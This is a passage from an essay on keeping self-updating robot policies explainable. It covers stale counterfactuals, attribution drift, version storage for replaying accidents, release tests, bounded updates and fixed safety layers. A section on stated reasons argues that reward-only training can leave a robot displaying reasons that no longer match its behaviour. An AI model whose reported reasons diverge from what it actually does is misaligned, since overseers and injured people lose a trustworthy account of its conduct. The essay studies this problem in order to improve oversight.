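Tests also poorly predict performance in conditions they don't cover. The model that Lu and colleagues trained without reasons succeeded in 98.5% of standard LIBERO tasks but only 67.6% after changes such as a different starting position for the robot. Ge and colleagues report that learned policies typically keep only 12% to 16% of their success on the RoboDojo tasks when the layout is random. A difference of a few percentage points between a readable policy and an opaque one on a standard test could easily disappear or reverse in a real warehouse.

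A readable policy isn't necessarily more robust. The programs that Fu and colleagues tested also failed most of the time after objects swapped places. But a person who reads the policy may notice the problem before anyone gets hurt. For example, Marton and colleagues trained a tree that consistently reached the goal in a grid with lava. When they read the tree, they saw that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid the lava. It had no rule for finding the goal, which was at the end of the wall in every training run. When they moved the goal and the lava to random places, the tree failed.

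The policy got a perfect test score despite this fault. The example is small, and nobody could read a VLA in the same way, so it doesn't justify replacing every VLA with a tree. But it is a reason not to compare policies only by their scores, because reading a policy can provide evidence about situations that nobody tested.

### Proof of reliability instead of explanations

Opponents of explanation duties can reply that better tests would solve this problem, so regulators should require proof that a robot is reliable and let companies use any policy that passes. The philosopher Alex John London makes this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. Medical theories that explained treatments neatly have often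 turned out to be wrong. London would therefore restrict an AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and would not require an explanation.

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether AI made it. Requiring explanations from all AI would give up its benefits even where nobody needs an explanation. The catch is that people can judge an AI system's reasons only if they already know which considerations should count. If they do, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

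Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, add the objection that requiring explanations from robots can hold them to a higher standard than people. People can't inspect their own brains, and the reasons they give for their decisions are often incomplete or made up afterwards, yet we let them drive forklifts after a practical test. If the toy warehouse doesn't require its human drivers to explain accurately how their brains reach decisions, it seems unfair to require an equivalent explanation from a robot that hits fewer people.

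This is a serious alternative. The injured worker would surely rather not have been hit than receive an excellent explanation. For a simple kind of failure, we can also calculate how much testing is enough. If the chance of a collision in any hour is p, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one collision in 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without a collision. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day could do this in 15 days.

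The calculation assumes that the test hours resemble later operation. If everybody in the test warehouse wears a vest, the toy robot could pass with a perfect record and then drive at a visitor without one. The testers would have to vary the clothing deliberately, but they have no reason to do so unless they suspect that vests matter. They would have learned this from a counterfactual explanation of a single stop. Explanations can make reliability tests much better, even if the decision to approve a robot rests on the tests.

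Robbins's catch is also less of a problem for robots than it may be elsewhere, because it is much easier to recognise a bad reason than to write a complete set of good ones. A warehouse manager can't write a program that finds every worker in a camera image, but she knows that whether the robot stops for a worker shouldn't depend on whether the worker is wearing a vest.

The reasons people give don't always reflect how they made a decision, so a law requiring perfectly faithful explanations from robots would be too strict. But a thousand robots running the same policy will all make the same mistake, while one driver's odd habit rarely spreads through a warehouse because drivers differ. Reliable people also have to explain themselves. For example, a forklift driver with a spotless record still has to answer questions after an accident, and the answers affect who pays and what the company changes.

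Evidence of reliability also goes out of date. Next year's aspirin will be the same substance as in the trials, but a warehouse may introduce a night shift, narrower aisles or a different uniform, and the 30,000 hours may then no longer represent the robot's work. The robot can change too. A frozen system needs new evidence whenever its maker issues a new version, which is expensive but possible. For a fleet that keeps learning, the manufacturer would have to show that each update leaves the old evidence valid. If 100 robots receive new parameters every minute, each version runs for less than two hours in total across the fleet before being replaced.

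## What happens to an explanation when the system changes itself

Updates can make both explanations and test results out of date. After an update, a robot may do exactly what it did before in the same situation, but for a different reason.

Suppose the toy robot's supervisors pressed the stop button whenever it drove towards someone without a vest, and training then used these corrections to change the three multipliers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the robot meets the worker in the vest again, at a closeness of 0.8 and a speed of 0.5, the score is 0.56 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.71. This is above the unchanged threshold of 0.58, so the robot stops as it did before.

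| | Old parameters | New parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Worker in a vest | 0.75, stops | 0.71, stops |
| Same worker without the vest | 0.55, drives on | 0.71, stops |
| Shapley values for the stop (closeness, speed, vest) | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Closeness needed to stop for a vest, at speed 0.5 | 0.46 | about 0.61 |
| Closeness needed to stop without a vest, at speed 0.5 | 0.86 | about 0.61 |

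Closeness alone now contributes 0.56, just short of the threshold, and speed supplies the rest. The vest's half of the credit has therefore passed to speed. "Worker in a vest close ahead" was a faithful message before the update, but it would be misleading now, because the robot would also stop without the vest. (It is still a true explanation of the stops the robot made under the old parameters, so an old log that contains it hasn't become wrong.)

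The update helps people without vests. But the robot now gets closer to a worker in a vest before it stops, and anyone who remembers the old explanation will still expect a vest to protect them.

### What robots changed in 2025 and 2026

A robot with a memory can change its behavior without any change to its parameters. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a VLA whose input includes a growing history of its attempts and their rewards. Its performance improved with experience, in simulation and on real robots, while its parameters stayed fixed. Unlike with most VLAs, the reason for such a robot's action can be a near miss a minute earlier. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced short-term and long-term memory for its own models, for tasks that last longer than ten minutes.

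Other robots update parameters on board. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the large VLA stays frozen and a much smaller network edits its proposed movements. The robot trains this small network while it practises, at hundreds of updates per second. On tasks such as driving a tiny screw, this made the most precise stages up to three times faster. The robot learned to plug in a network cable from 15 minutes of practice data (two hours in total, with resets), and half of its final attempts were faster than any human demonstration. The company ran these tests itself, and it mentions learning during deployment only as a possibility.

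AgiBot says it has already used reinforcement learning on a pilot production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The company says its robots learned new skills there in tens of minutes and then completed every task over extended operation (*AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system*, The Robot Report, 2025).

The best-documented cases are fleets that pool their experience. After *SOP*, AgiBot researchers used reinforcement learning with 16 two-armed robots in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The robots restocked shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails and packed shoes for four hours, producing about 60 hours of experience in total. A central computer sent out new parameters after every 50 training steps. On the four longest tasks, the average score reached 0.91, compared with 0.79 before the robots learned from this shared experience and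 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The espresso-making robot of Amin and colleagues is not such a case, because its training method collects experience first and retrains afterwards.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains a policy on data from up to 96 AgiBot robots. People gave no further demonstrations or corrections, but they marked every attempt as a success or failure and reset every scene, which made this closer to a training exercise than to ordinary work. Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. With only eight robots contributing, however, the policy became worse at this task than it had been at the start.

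Some systems change their own code instead. *RoboRSI* (2026) keeps a library of skills written as programs, and any revision that passes a check goes into use in the next episode. *RoboRSI* also describes ENPIRE, which comes closest to a robot that changes how it learns because it uses physical experiments to refine both learned policies and the code that trains them.

*RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) combines both kinds of change. When the policy fails, GPT-6 Astra looks for a program that completes the task. Successful programs can join the skill library, and the movements they produce become training data for the policy. Over eight rounds in simulation, the policy's success rate without help from the programs rose from 11.0% to 84.1%. The researchers then ran the finished code, without further changes, on a real Unitree G1-D robot, where it collected 120 demonstrations. A policy trained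 on these succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 80% for one trained on 200 human demonstrations.

*SEAR* (2026) points out that the results of these self-improving systems can't be compared because each system uses its own test procedure. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) classifies 30 systems in which robots run on AI-written code, and at least 11 of them have no way of improving themselves through feedback, memory or search.

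### Explanations that expire

Under the old parameters, a worker without a vest scores 0.40 at a closeness of 0.5 and a speed of 0.5, and the robot drives on. The company tells him, truthfully, that with a vest the score would have been 0.60 and the robot would have stopped. He buys a vest. After the update, he scores 0.50 in the same spot with or without the vest, and the robot drives on.

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how often counterfactuals fail in this way. They trained small classifiers on 1,000 artificial data points and generated counterfactuals with a method meant to withstand changes to the model. The classifiers then learned from 2,000 more points while the pattern in the data gradually shifted. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that still worked at the end.

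| Artificial data | Weighted-sum classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | 29% | 35% |
| Sine | 75% | 71% |
| SEA | 100% | 99% |

In the first dataset, the boundary between the two classes rotates over time, so advice about how to cross it soon points in the wrong direction. The tree's 35% is very uncertain because the result varied widely over five repeats. The table leaves out cases where the person would now get the desired outcome without changing anything, like the man without the vest at a closeness of 0.8. The results range from 29% to 100%, so a robot maker can't use the study to predict how long its own explanations will last, but the study does show that a counterfactual can fail even if its method was designed to be robust.

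Attributions can also change while a system keeps giving the right answers. In *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023) studied this in classifiers that learned new categories in stages. After the last stage, they compared each network's SHAP values, which are widely used estimates of Shapley values, with those of a network that had learned all the categories at once.

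For images, the SHAP values drifted roughly two to seven times as far without replay, a method that keeps mixing examples from earlier stages into training. In a network that recognised spoken commands, replay raised accuracy from about 20% to between 80% and 90%, but the SHAP values drifted further than without it, which a company monitoring only accuracy would have missed.

The speech result is weaker than it looks because the measure compares only the total of the positive SHAP values, so two explanations with positive values at entirely different moments in a recording could count as identical. Cossu and colleagues also measured drift as the distance from another network's explanations, so a large drift doesn't mean that an explanation was wrong about the network it described. Neither this study nor the one on counterfactuals used robots.

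### Decisions that nobody can rerun

Suppose the toy robot drove into the man without the vest at 10:14 and received its new parameters at 10:16. An investigator finds a record of closeness 0.8, speed 0.5 and no vest, enters these into the robot's current policy and gets 0.71. With that score the robot would have stopped, so she blames the brakes. But the brakes worked, and the policy in force at 10:14 had scored the scene at 0.55.

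*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a system that would help her avoid this mistake. Its robots get their movements from cloud servers, which label each reply with the version of the policy that computed it. She would need this label because two robots side by side may be running different versions, so she might learn little about one by testing the other.

A version number is useful only if someone kept that version's parameters. The system periodically saves its training state so it can resume after a fault, but that doesn't require keeping every version a robot has used.

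Limited storage is a poor reason for a fleet like this to lose earlier versions of its policy. A VLA with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 GB at two bytes per parameter. One recorded attempt at packing a phone takes up 1.58 GB, and each robot sends one about every four minutes. Together, 96 robots send about 150 GB every four minutes, as much as 25 copies of the policy.

Decisions are harder to reconstruct when a robot learns on board. At 200 updates per second, it goes through 12,000 sets of parameters in a minute. Each set is small, but the investigator would have to know which one produced the movement. A robot with a memory, like the one in *VLRLA*, still has its parameters after an accident, but the same camera image may lead to a different action unless the investigator also restores the history the robot had accumulated by then.

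### Why the robot now acts differently

An operator who saw the robot drive past a man yesterday and stop for him today may well ask what changed. She can get part of the answer by comparing the two sets of multipliers, which show that the vest no longer matters. To explain why, someone has to know that supervisors kept pressing the stop button for people without vests.

In a large fleet, that history is much more complicated. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, when an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end. It then finds about ten similar stretches from successful attempts by any of the robots and trains on those more often. The effect of each failure fades as new ones arrive. One robot's new way of closing a box may therefore come from a second robot's success, which training emphasised because a third robot failed.

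In a test with 16 robots, turning this selection off reduced the success rate at packing phones from 86.7% to 64.2%. An explanation of the fleet's behaviour that mentioned only "successful experience" would therefore leave out much of what shaped it.

One way to test whether an episode caused a change is to retrain the system without that episode. The researchers who studied a robot's recovery from failed grasps did this with a fixed set of recordings. The test is harder to run on a fleet that learns as it works. Without the episode, the next policy would have been slightly different, so the robots would have moved differently and made different recordings from then on. Retraining on the stored recordings can't show what the different recordings would have contained.

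Changes to code are easier to trace. The system that Liu and colleagues built stores the circumstances of each failure, the solutions it tried and which of them worked, so an engineer can read why a new skill exists. However, another AI model wrote the diagnoses of the failures, and they may be rationalisations. The engineer can more easily check whether a repair worked than whether the diagnosis was right. The policy that learned from those repairs is no easier to interpret than before.

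### Tools fitted to the old parameters

A sparse autoencoder learns how one version of a network stores information, and an update can change how the network stores it. In the small example from the section on computed explanations, the network registered a vest by adding 0.6 to one internal value and 0.8 to another. If an update swaps these amounts, the new pair of values points in nearly the same direction as the old one, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical directions.

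The old autoencoder still expects 0.6 and 0.8. It can account for the new values as three quarters of a vest plus a closeness of 0.35:

0.75 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.35 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0.6)

This adds up, but nobody is standing at a closeness of 0.35, so an engineer who relied on the reading would wrongly conclude that a worker was there.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found a similar gap in a real network, a small Google language model with about a billion parameters. He fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks, such as arithmetic and refusing harmful requests, and examined them with autoencoders trained on the original model. The similarity between the raw internal values before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96, but for the autoencoders' readings it fell as low as 0.557.

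The largest drop was in a late layer of the copy trained on logical reasoning. Its readings had fallen to a similarity of 0.740 after only 400 training examples and kept falling until training ended at 2,000 examples. A brief update may therefore be enough to make a tool unreliable. In the early layers, similarity stayed at 0.87 or higher throughout.

Chopra treats the lower similarity as evidence that fine-tuning changed what the network represents, but some of the difference may come from the autoencoder. These autoencoders set any feature below a threshold to zero, so a tiny change in the network can switch a feature off. The old autoencoder alone isn't enough to separate the two causes. The study is also weak evidence about robots, because it is one independent researcher's work on one small language model. He didn't test probes, small classifiers trained to detect a single quantity such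 as "worker ahead", but they are also fitted to the internal values of one version of a network.

The same problem arose in the software for the 96-robot fleet. To compare failed attempts with successful ones, the software uses part of the VLA to convert camera images into lists of numbers. If that part changed with every update, new lists would no longer be comparable with stored ones, so the designers use a frozen copy of it for all comparisons.

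Freezing part of a policy also keeps some explanation tools accurate. When Wang and colleagues trained their fleet online, they updated only the action expert and froze the part that handles images and language, so an autoencoder for the frozen part would still fit. But Jin and colleagues studied π0.5, whose design Wang's policy follows, and found that removing single features did far more damage in the action expert than in the image and language part. The tools would therefore stay accurate for the part that is less useful to an engineer trying to explain why a movement changed.

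The small network that Physical Intelligence trains on board the robot can edit the movement proposed by the frozen vision-language-action model (VLA). Any tool fitted to the VLA can still explain the proposed movement, but the robot may carry out an edited one.

### Stated reasons that training ignores

In Wang and colleagues' fleet, an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The 96-robot fleet also learns from a record of success or failure. Neither signal would change if a robot gave a false reason for what it did.

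Suppose an engineer wrote the toy robot's on-screen message, "Worker in a vest close ahead", before the update. Training then changes the multipliers but not the message. The robot stops correctly and earns its reward, but the screen now shows the wrong reason.

If a robot with Wang and colleagues' design also wrote reasons, it could develop the same fault. Its language part stays frozen during online training, so it would tend to write the same text about the same scene while its movements changed. Even if the text and the movements matched before the update, the reward would not keep them matched.

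This is an inference from how the training works, and the evidence from driving models is mixed. In Foutter and colleagues' tests, rewarding a model only for accurate paths made its traces consistent more often, but most still contained an inconsistency. Training on results can therefore improve stated reasons, but a manufacturer can't assume it has without checking.

### Whether a system can explain its future versions

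In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how they are written. It is the basis for the most impressive argument that no system can explain what it will become, and some people might conclude that trying to explain systems that change themselves is hopeless.

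For any program X, someone could build a controller that keeps a robot parked while X runs and, if X ever finishes, starts the robot and ignores people in its way. A procedure that could always determine whether a controller will ever ignore people could therefore determine whether X will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no procedure can check every controller this way.

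If a robot could rewrite itself as any program, no procedure could reliably decide for every rewrite whether the robot would still stop for people. An explanation such as "It stops because someone is close" is a claim about behaviour, so no procedure could reliably check it for every rewrite either.

But the theorem is about all programs, and it doesn't stop us from proving things about a particular one. The toy rule is a program, and we have worked out exactly when it stops. A robot could also reject any rewrite that it can't check. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) mentions VASO, which revises a robot's skills using counterexamples from a model checker, a tool that searches systematically for ways a program could break a rule.

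The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever, but a robot's controller has to produce its next movement within a fraction of a second. If a program must finish within a fixed time using a fixed amount of memory, someone could in principle run it on every possible input and see what it does.

Most self-modifying robots are an even narrower case, because they change only the numbers in a network with a fixed structure. The computer stores each number with limited precision, so there are finitely many possible versions, and each one always finishes its calculation. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, but there are far too many versions and inputs to check one by one.

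If updates have a limit, nobody has to check them one by one. Suppose the toy robot may go on learning, but no multiplier may ever be more than 0.05 away from 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the threshold stays fixed. For a worker without a vest at a closeness of 0.8 and a speed of 0.5, the lowest score any permitted version could produce is

0.65 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.645

A vest could lower this only to 0.595, because its multiplier can't go below −0.05. Both scores are above 0.58, so every permitted version of the robot will stop for him, whether or not he wears a vest. This explanation applies even to versions that don't exist yet.

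The limit has to apply to the distance from a fixed starting point. If each update could move a multiplier by 0.05 from its last value, four updates could restore the vest's old weight of 0.2. Some current systems discourage large changes without forbidding them. Liu and colleagues, for example, penalize changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks, but a large enough improvement elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

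For a VLA, a hard limit on each parameter wouldn't be enough either, because billions of tiny changes can add up to a different movement. Nobody can do the equivalent of the calculation above for a network of that size, but a company could do it for a small safety rule around the VLA.

A simpler reason a learning robot can't fully describe its next version is that the new parameters will depend on what happens in the aisle tomorrow. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point that people can't predict what they will only discover later, because they would then already know it. This rules out a complete forecast, but the limit in the toy example holds whatever happens tomorrow.

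Explaining a new version before it moves a robot doesn't require a forecast, because training has already produced its parameters. But a fleet like the one in *SOP* starts using new parameters almost immediately, so anyone who wanted to examine them first would have to delay the update.

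## Methods for keeping a changing system explainable

Keeping every version of a policy is the most useful step towards explaining a robot that changes itself, because several other methods need an old version for comparison. Engineers can also test explanations before each release, explain what an update changed, train the robot to keep its reasons, limit what training may alter, or put a fixed safety rule around the learned part. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from language models, image classifiers and fraud detectors, so it is unclear how well some of them would work on a robot.

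### Keeping every version

A company that saved a 6 GB copy of a 3-billion-parameter policy every hour would need about 52.6 TB of storage for a year of copies. If only a part with 20 million parameters learns and the rest stays frozen, each copy takes up 40 MB, and a year of copies takes up about 350 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk.

If a fleet receives new parameters every minute, hourly copies would miss most versions. Saving every version would take about 3,150 TB a year for the whole policy, or 21 TB for the small part. The fleet needs only one copy of each version, however many robots run it. A company with a hundred robots could therefore easily afford to store 21 TB a year, but having to store 3,150 TB would be a good reason to update less often.

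To replay a decision, an investigator also needs a record of what the robot sensed. A phone-packing robot's recordings take up about 24 GB an hour, four times as much as a full copy of the policy. A company could keep only the recordings made around the time of stops and collisions, but then someone has to notice an incident before the software deletes its recording.

Because many policies draw their actions at random, the investigator also needs the random numbers or the seed that generated them. She needs the same software around the policy, too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on pairs of possible and impossible scenes. When the researchers repaired a fault in the test software, without changing the model, videos or tests, 41 of 2,024 verdicts changed. Accuracy moved by only 0.2 percentage points because the changes nearly cancelled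 out. A single changed verdict could matter a great deal in a replay, because the investigator is asking about one decision.

Saving the training data does not replace saving the parameters, because repeating the training can give a different result. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained a language model on two different graphics cards with the same code and seed, and the results differed by 2.9 percentage points.

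He, Huang and Sick (2022), in *Design of Explainability Module with Experts in the Loop*, propose that an expert review each update, back up the model if the update succeeded, and restore the last backup if it failed. They report no experiments. The design is meant to keep a model working and stores only successful versions. If a robot ever ran a failed version, an investigator would most want to see that one.

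Replay recovers the decision, but the investigator still has to explain it. She can change the inputs or use any other method for explaining a frozen policy, but these methods have the same weaknesses as before.

### Testing explanations before release

Engineers can keep a bank of test cases and run the old and new versions on all of them before each release. They then compare the actions and the explanations, and hold the update back if the difference exceeds a threshold. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), which tracks how a text model's attributions shift during training, provides a simple measure:

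drift = 1 − rank correlation between the old and new attributions

The rank correlation compares only the order of the inputs by importance. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses, so drift runs from 0 to 2. The drift for the whole bank is the average over its cases.

When the toy robot stopped for the worker in the vest, closeness, speed and the vest contributed 0.40, 0.15 and 0.20 to the score. After the update, they contributed 0.56, 0.15 and 0. Speed and the vest swapped places in the ranking, which gives a drift of 0.5. If the engineers use the Shapley values for the decision instead, the same update gives a drift of 1.5. A drift threshold is therefore meaningless unless they also state whether the attributions explain the score or the decision.

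The measure can also miss a dangerous change. If the update had only lowered the vest's multiplier from 0.2 to 0.16, the order of the three contributions would have stayed the same and the drift would have been 0. But with closeness and speed both at 0.5, the score for a worker in a vest would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.56, and the robot would no longer have stopped for him. So the bank has to compare actions as well. *Alteron* (2026), a tool that compares the behaviour of text classifiers across versions, flagged 16 regressions in three rounds of updates, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

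Some explanation methods produce a different explanation each time they run. *FMMO* (2026) rejects the popular method LIME because nobody could tell whether a change in its explanations came from its random sampling or from real drift. Engineers can partly solve this problem by explaining the old version of the system twice and counting a later change as drift only if it exceeds the difference between those two runs.

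The rule for releasing an update matters as much as the measure. Suppose a company allows a score to fall by at most 0.05, an update lowers it by 0.20, and the tests measure the change with a standard error of 0.10. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates that the company would release this update about 56% of the time if it blocks updates only when it detects harm, but less than 0.1% of the time if it requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance.

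Under the stricter rule, an update that changed nothing would pass only about 13% of the time with the same tests. To raise that to 80%, the company would need about 25 times as many tests. The company may be tempted to relax the rule for an update it likes, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the rule before the comparison begins. It also recommends stopping if the old version fails under the current test setup, because the comparison then has no fixed reference.

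A strict limit on drift would have blocked the toy robot's update, even though the update removed a fault. Software can detect that the vest no longer matters, but a person has to decide whether it should matter. A large drift should therefore lead to a review by a person, and He and colleagues also leave this review to experts. Nobody can review a new version every minute, so the fleet would have to learn more slowly or release its updates in batches.

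Even if an update passes, the company should compute new explanations. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained one fraud detector on early payment data and four more on later periods. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five inputs ranked highest in it with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. The old explanations still picked out inputs that mattered to the retrained detectors, but they were consistently less faithful than new ones, though the gap did not grow over time. The study used a single dataset, but recomputing an explanation usually takes much less computation than training the new version.

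If a robot writes out its reasons, the test bank should also include cases in which engineers overwrite that text and check whether the robot's movement changes to match. Otherwise the robot could pass every test of its actions even after its stated reasons had become false.

### Explaining the change itself

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the change itself needs an explanation, because comparing two versions of a system doesn't reveal what caused the difference. It lists ten requirements for such an explanation, including a control that separates the effect of a particular update from the effect of training in general, and an experiment that tests the supposed cause.

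They illustrate this with language models that they deliberately trained on bad medical advice. Before the training, the smallest model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of 93 urgent cases. The training lowered that rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A control copy trained on correct advice with the same settings showed no significant change, so the bad advice probably caused the drop, rather than the additional training itself.

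In one example, an attribution method applied to the new model gave the most weight to the word "headache". But "mild" had gained the most weight since the old version, which fits a model that has learned to play down symptoms. *Delta-Audit* (2025) also compares attributions between versions and relates the differences to changes in behaviour.

Ciaperoni and colleagues tested for a cause inside the network by copying the internal values of one late layer from the old model into the new one as it generated text. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the old model's rate by 18.3 points, and copying an early layer into the new model had no significant effect, so the late layer evidently carried part of the change.

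They also trained one sparse autoencoder on internal values from both models, so that it was not fitted only to the old parameters. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had weakened, and none of those eight was among the new model's 20 strongest. An engineer who examined only the new model would have missed that these features had weakened.

Finally, they looked for the training examples behind a particular piece of bad advice. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction during training, so the researchers searched for examples that push in the same direction as the bad answer would. The closest match described possible heart-attack symptoms and attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain. This suggests that the example contributed to the bad advice, but retraining without it would give stronger evidence. The researchers who studied a robot's recovery from failed grasps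 ran that kind of test.

Engineers could train a second copy of the toy robot for just as long but leave out the moments when supervisors pressed the stop button. If the vest's multiplier also fell to 0 in that copy, the supervisors' corrections would not explain the change.

A control copy roughly doubles the cost of training and is difficult to make for a fleet whose robots collect different experience after every update. The medical example was easy because the researchers had planted the cause and knew where to look. Ciaperoni and colleagues want companies to write a "transition report" for every material update as a condition of release. That is reasonable for a few large updates a year. The reports would also help outsiders, who can compare the answers of two versions but usually can't see the internal values or the training data.

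### Training a robot to keep its reasons

Engineers can also make stable explanations part of the training goal. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, did this with image classifiers that learned new categories in stages. The classifier keeps some of its old training images, each with a saliency map of what it relied on at the time. Later training penalises changes to those maps:

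total error = classification error + average difference between the new and stored maps

A compact map takes up only 196 bytes, compared with about 150,000 for the uncompressed image. On a standard set of small photographs, the penalty raised accuracy by 2% to 4% on average, probably because preserving the reasons for a classifier's decisions also reduces forgetting.

However, the stored reasons may be bad ones. The toy robot's stored explanation would give the vest 0.20 of the score, so the penalty would work against the supervisors' corrections and help preserve the fault. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) identifies this problem in Ebrahimi and colleagues' method and its successors. If a classifier already relies on the background when it stores a map, later training teaches it to keep doing so.

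Their alternative takes the reasons from outside the classifier. A language model lists the visible features of each category, such as a bird's curved beak, and an image tool locates those features in the stored pictures. Training then rewards the classifier for relying on the parts of the picture where they appear. A second term in the training objective discourages it from shifting its attention to new parts of the background.

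| Test (smaller of two networks) | Stored maps | Listed features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bird species | 72.2% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy on skin conditions, where skin tone can mislead | 38.7% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy on photographs with misleading noise | 31.5% | 64.2% |
| Overlap between saliency map and bird | 52.6% | 58.8% |

An explanation can keep its structure without remaining faithful, as Ozechi concludes and as the toy robot's unchanged message showed after the update. A network trained to produce maps that fall on the beak might learn to do so while relying on something else. The two tests with misleading cues are better evidence than the maps, because a classifier that still relied on the cue would do badly on the tests whatever its maps showed.

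The method also depends on a good list of features. A language model asked to describe a warehouse worker might well mention a high-visibility vest, and training would then strengthen the fault, so someone who knows the job should check the list. Elisha and colleagues tested only image classifiers. For a robot, someone would also have to list the right reasons for each movement.

### Limits on what training can change

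If learning changes only a part of the robot that engineers can read, they can read every update. Marfil and colleagues review robots that are meant to extend their own knowledge in this way. They adopt J. Wyatt's definition, in which a self-understanding system explicitly represents gaps in its knowledge and a self-extending system can fill them. The robot explains an unexpected event, a person confirms the explanation, and the robot adds it to its knowledge. To look for the cause of a perceptual error, the robot may first recreate the scene in an internal simulation.

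The review lists nine examples of how research robots represent knowledge for explanations. It places six at the level of predicting what an action will do and three at the level of answering "Why this instead of that?" One of the six is a graph of the steps for moving a trolley. The robot finds and approaches the trolley, then picks it up or, if there isn't enough space, asks a person to load it. An operator could easily read a new branch of such a graph, but people adjust this one by hand, so the robot does not yet extend it. The graph also doesn't describe the arm movements that a VLA learns.

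Another approach leaves the parameters unreadable but limits how far they can move. Liu, Lu and colleagues start from language models that companies release in compressed form, with each parameter rounded to one of 16 levels. Many slightly different values round to the same level, and training may move each parameter only within that interval:

parameter in use = released parameter + room × (a number between −1 and 1)

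The room is the distance to the nearer end of the interval, minus a small margin. Training sets the number in brackets, so it can't push the parameter outside the interval.

The paper proves that rounding the updated model again reproduces the released file exactly, as long as the scale of the levels stays fixed and the computer stores the parameters precisely enough. Anyone with the released file and the update can check this. The update is a separate file, and discarding it restores the original model. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the original takes up 12.2 GB and the update between 0.1 and 0.4 GB, so keeping several versions also takes less storage. The paper also proves that if each update builds on the last, the room left for further updates shrinks on average, provided that updates raise and lower parameters equally often.

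In tests, compressed models from several companies learned 83% to 99% of a set of new facts. A model with 8 billion parameters went through six rounds of learning, with regular rehearsal and occasional re-rounding to restore room for learning. It kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned in each earlier round, but it learned only about half as much in the last round as in the first, and its score on one general test fell by 13.7 points. In two other long runs, one parameter out of 1.4 billion left its interval because of a numerical error at the edge.

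None of this guarantees that the updated model behaves like the original, as Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula for how much its output might change gave values 16 to 383 times too small. Even in the toy robot, behavior can change within the permitted limits. If we round its multipliers to one decimal place, training may move them between 0.45 and 0.55, 0.25 and 0.35, and 0.15 and 0.25. The score for the man without a vest could then be anything from 0.485 to 0.615, so some permitted versions would stop for him and others would not, although all of them round to the same file. Every permitted version would still stop for the worker in the vest, whose score would be at least 0.635, and none could ignore the vest, because the interval for its multiplier excludes 0.

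Whether a limit settles the robot's behaviour therefore matters for explanations, but nobody has shown that one does in a network as large as a VLA. It is also unknown whether the method can teach skills, which a robot needs more than facts, or whether the cycle of learning and re-rounding can continue indefinitely. Of the 206 groups of experiments behind the paper, 190 used a single random seed, including every experiment on models with 27 billion parameters or more.

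### A fixed safety layer

A company can let the policy learn freely and put a few lines of ordinary code between it and the wheels. Suppose the code stops the toy robot whenever a distance sensor reads a closeness of 0.7 or more. Updates to the policy don't change this rule, so it protects the man without the vest before and after an update. "Stopped because something was too close" remains a true explanation of every stop the code makes. An engineer can check the rule completely, but she also has to check the sensor and confirm that 0.7 leaves enough room to brake at the robot's top speed. If a learned network estimated the distance, an update to that network could change when the robot stops without any change to the rule.

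The layer's log can also reveal faults in the policy. At a speed of 0.5, the old policy stopped before closeness reached 0.7 only for workers in vests, so the code would have intervened only for people without vests, and someone reading the log might have noticed. The updated policy stops for everyone before that point, so the code would hardly ever intervene at that speed. A sudden rise in interventions after an update would be an easily obtained warning that the policy had changed for the worse.

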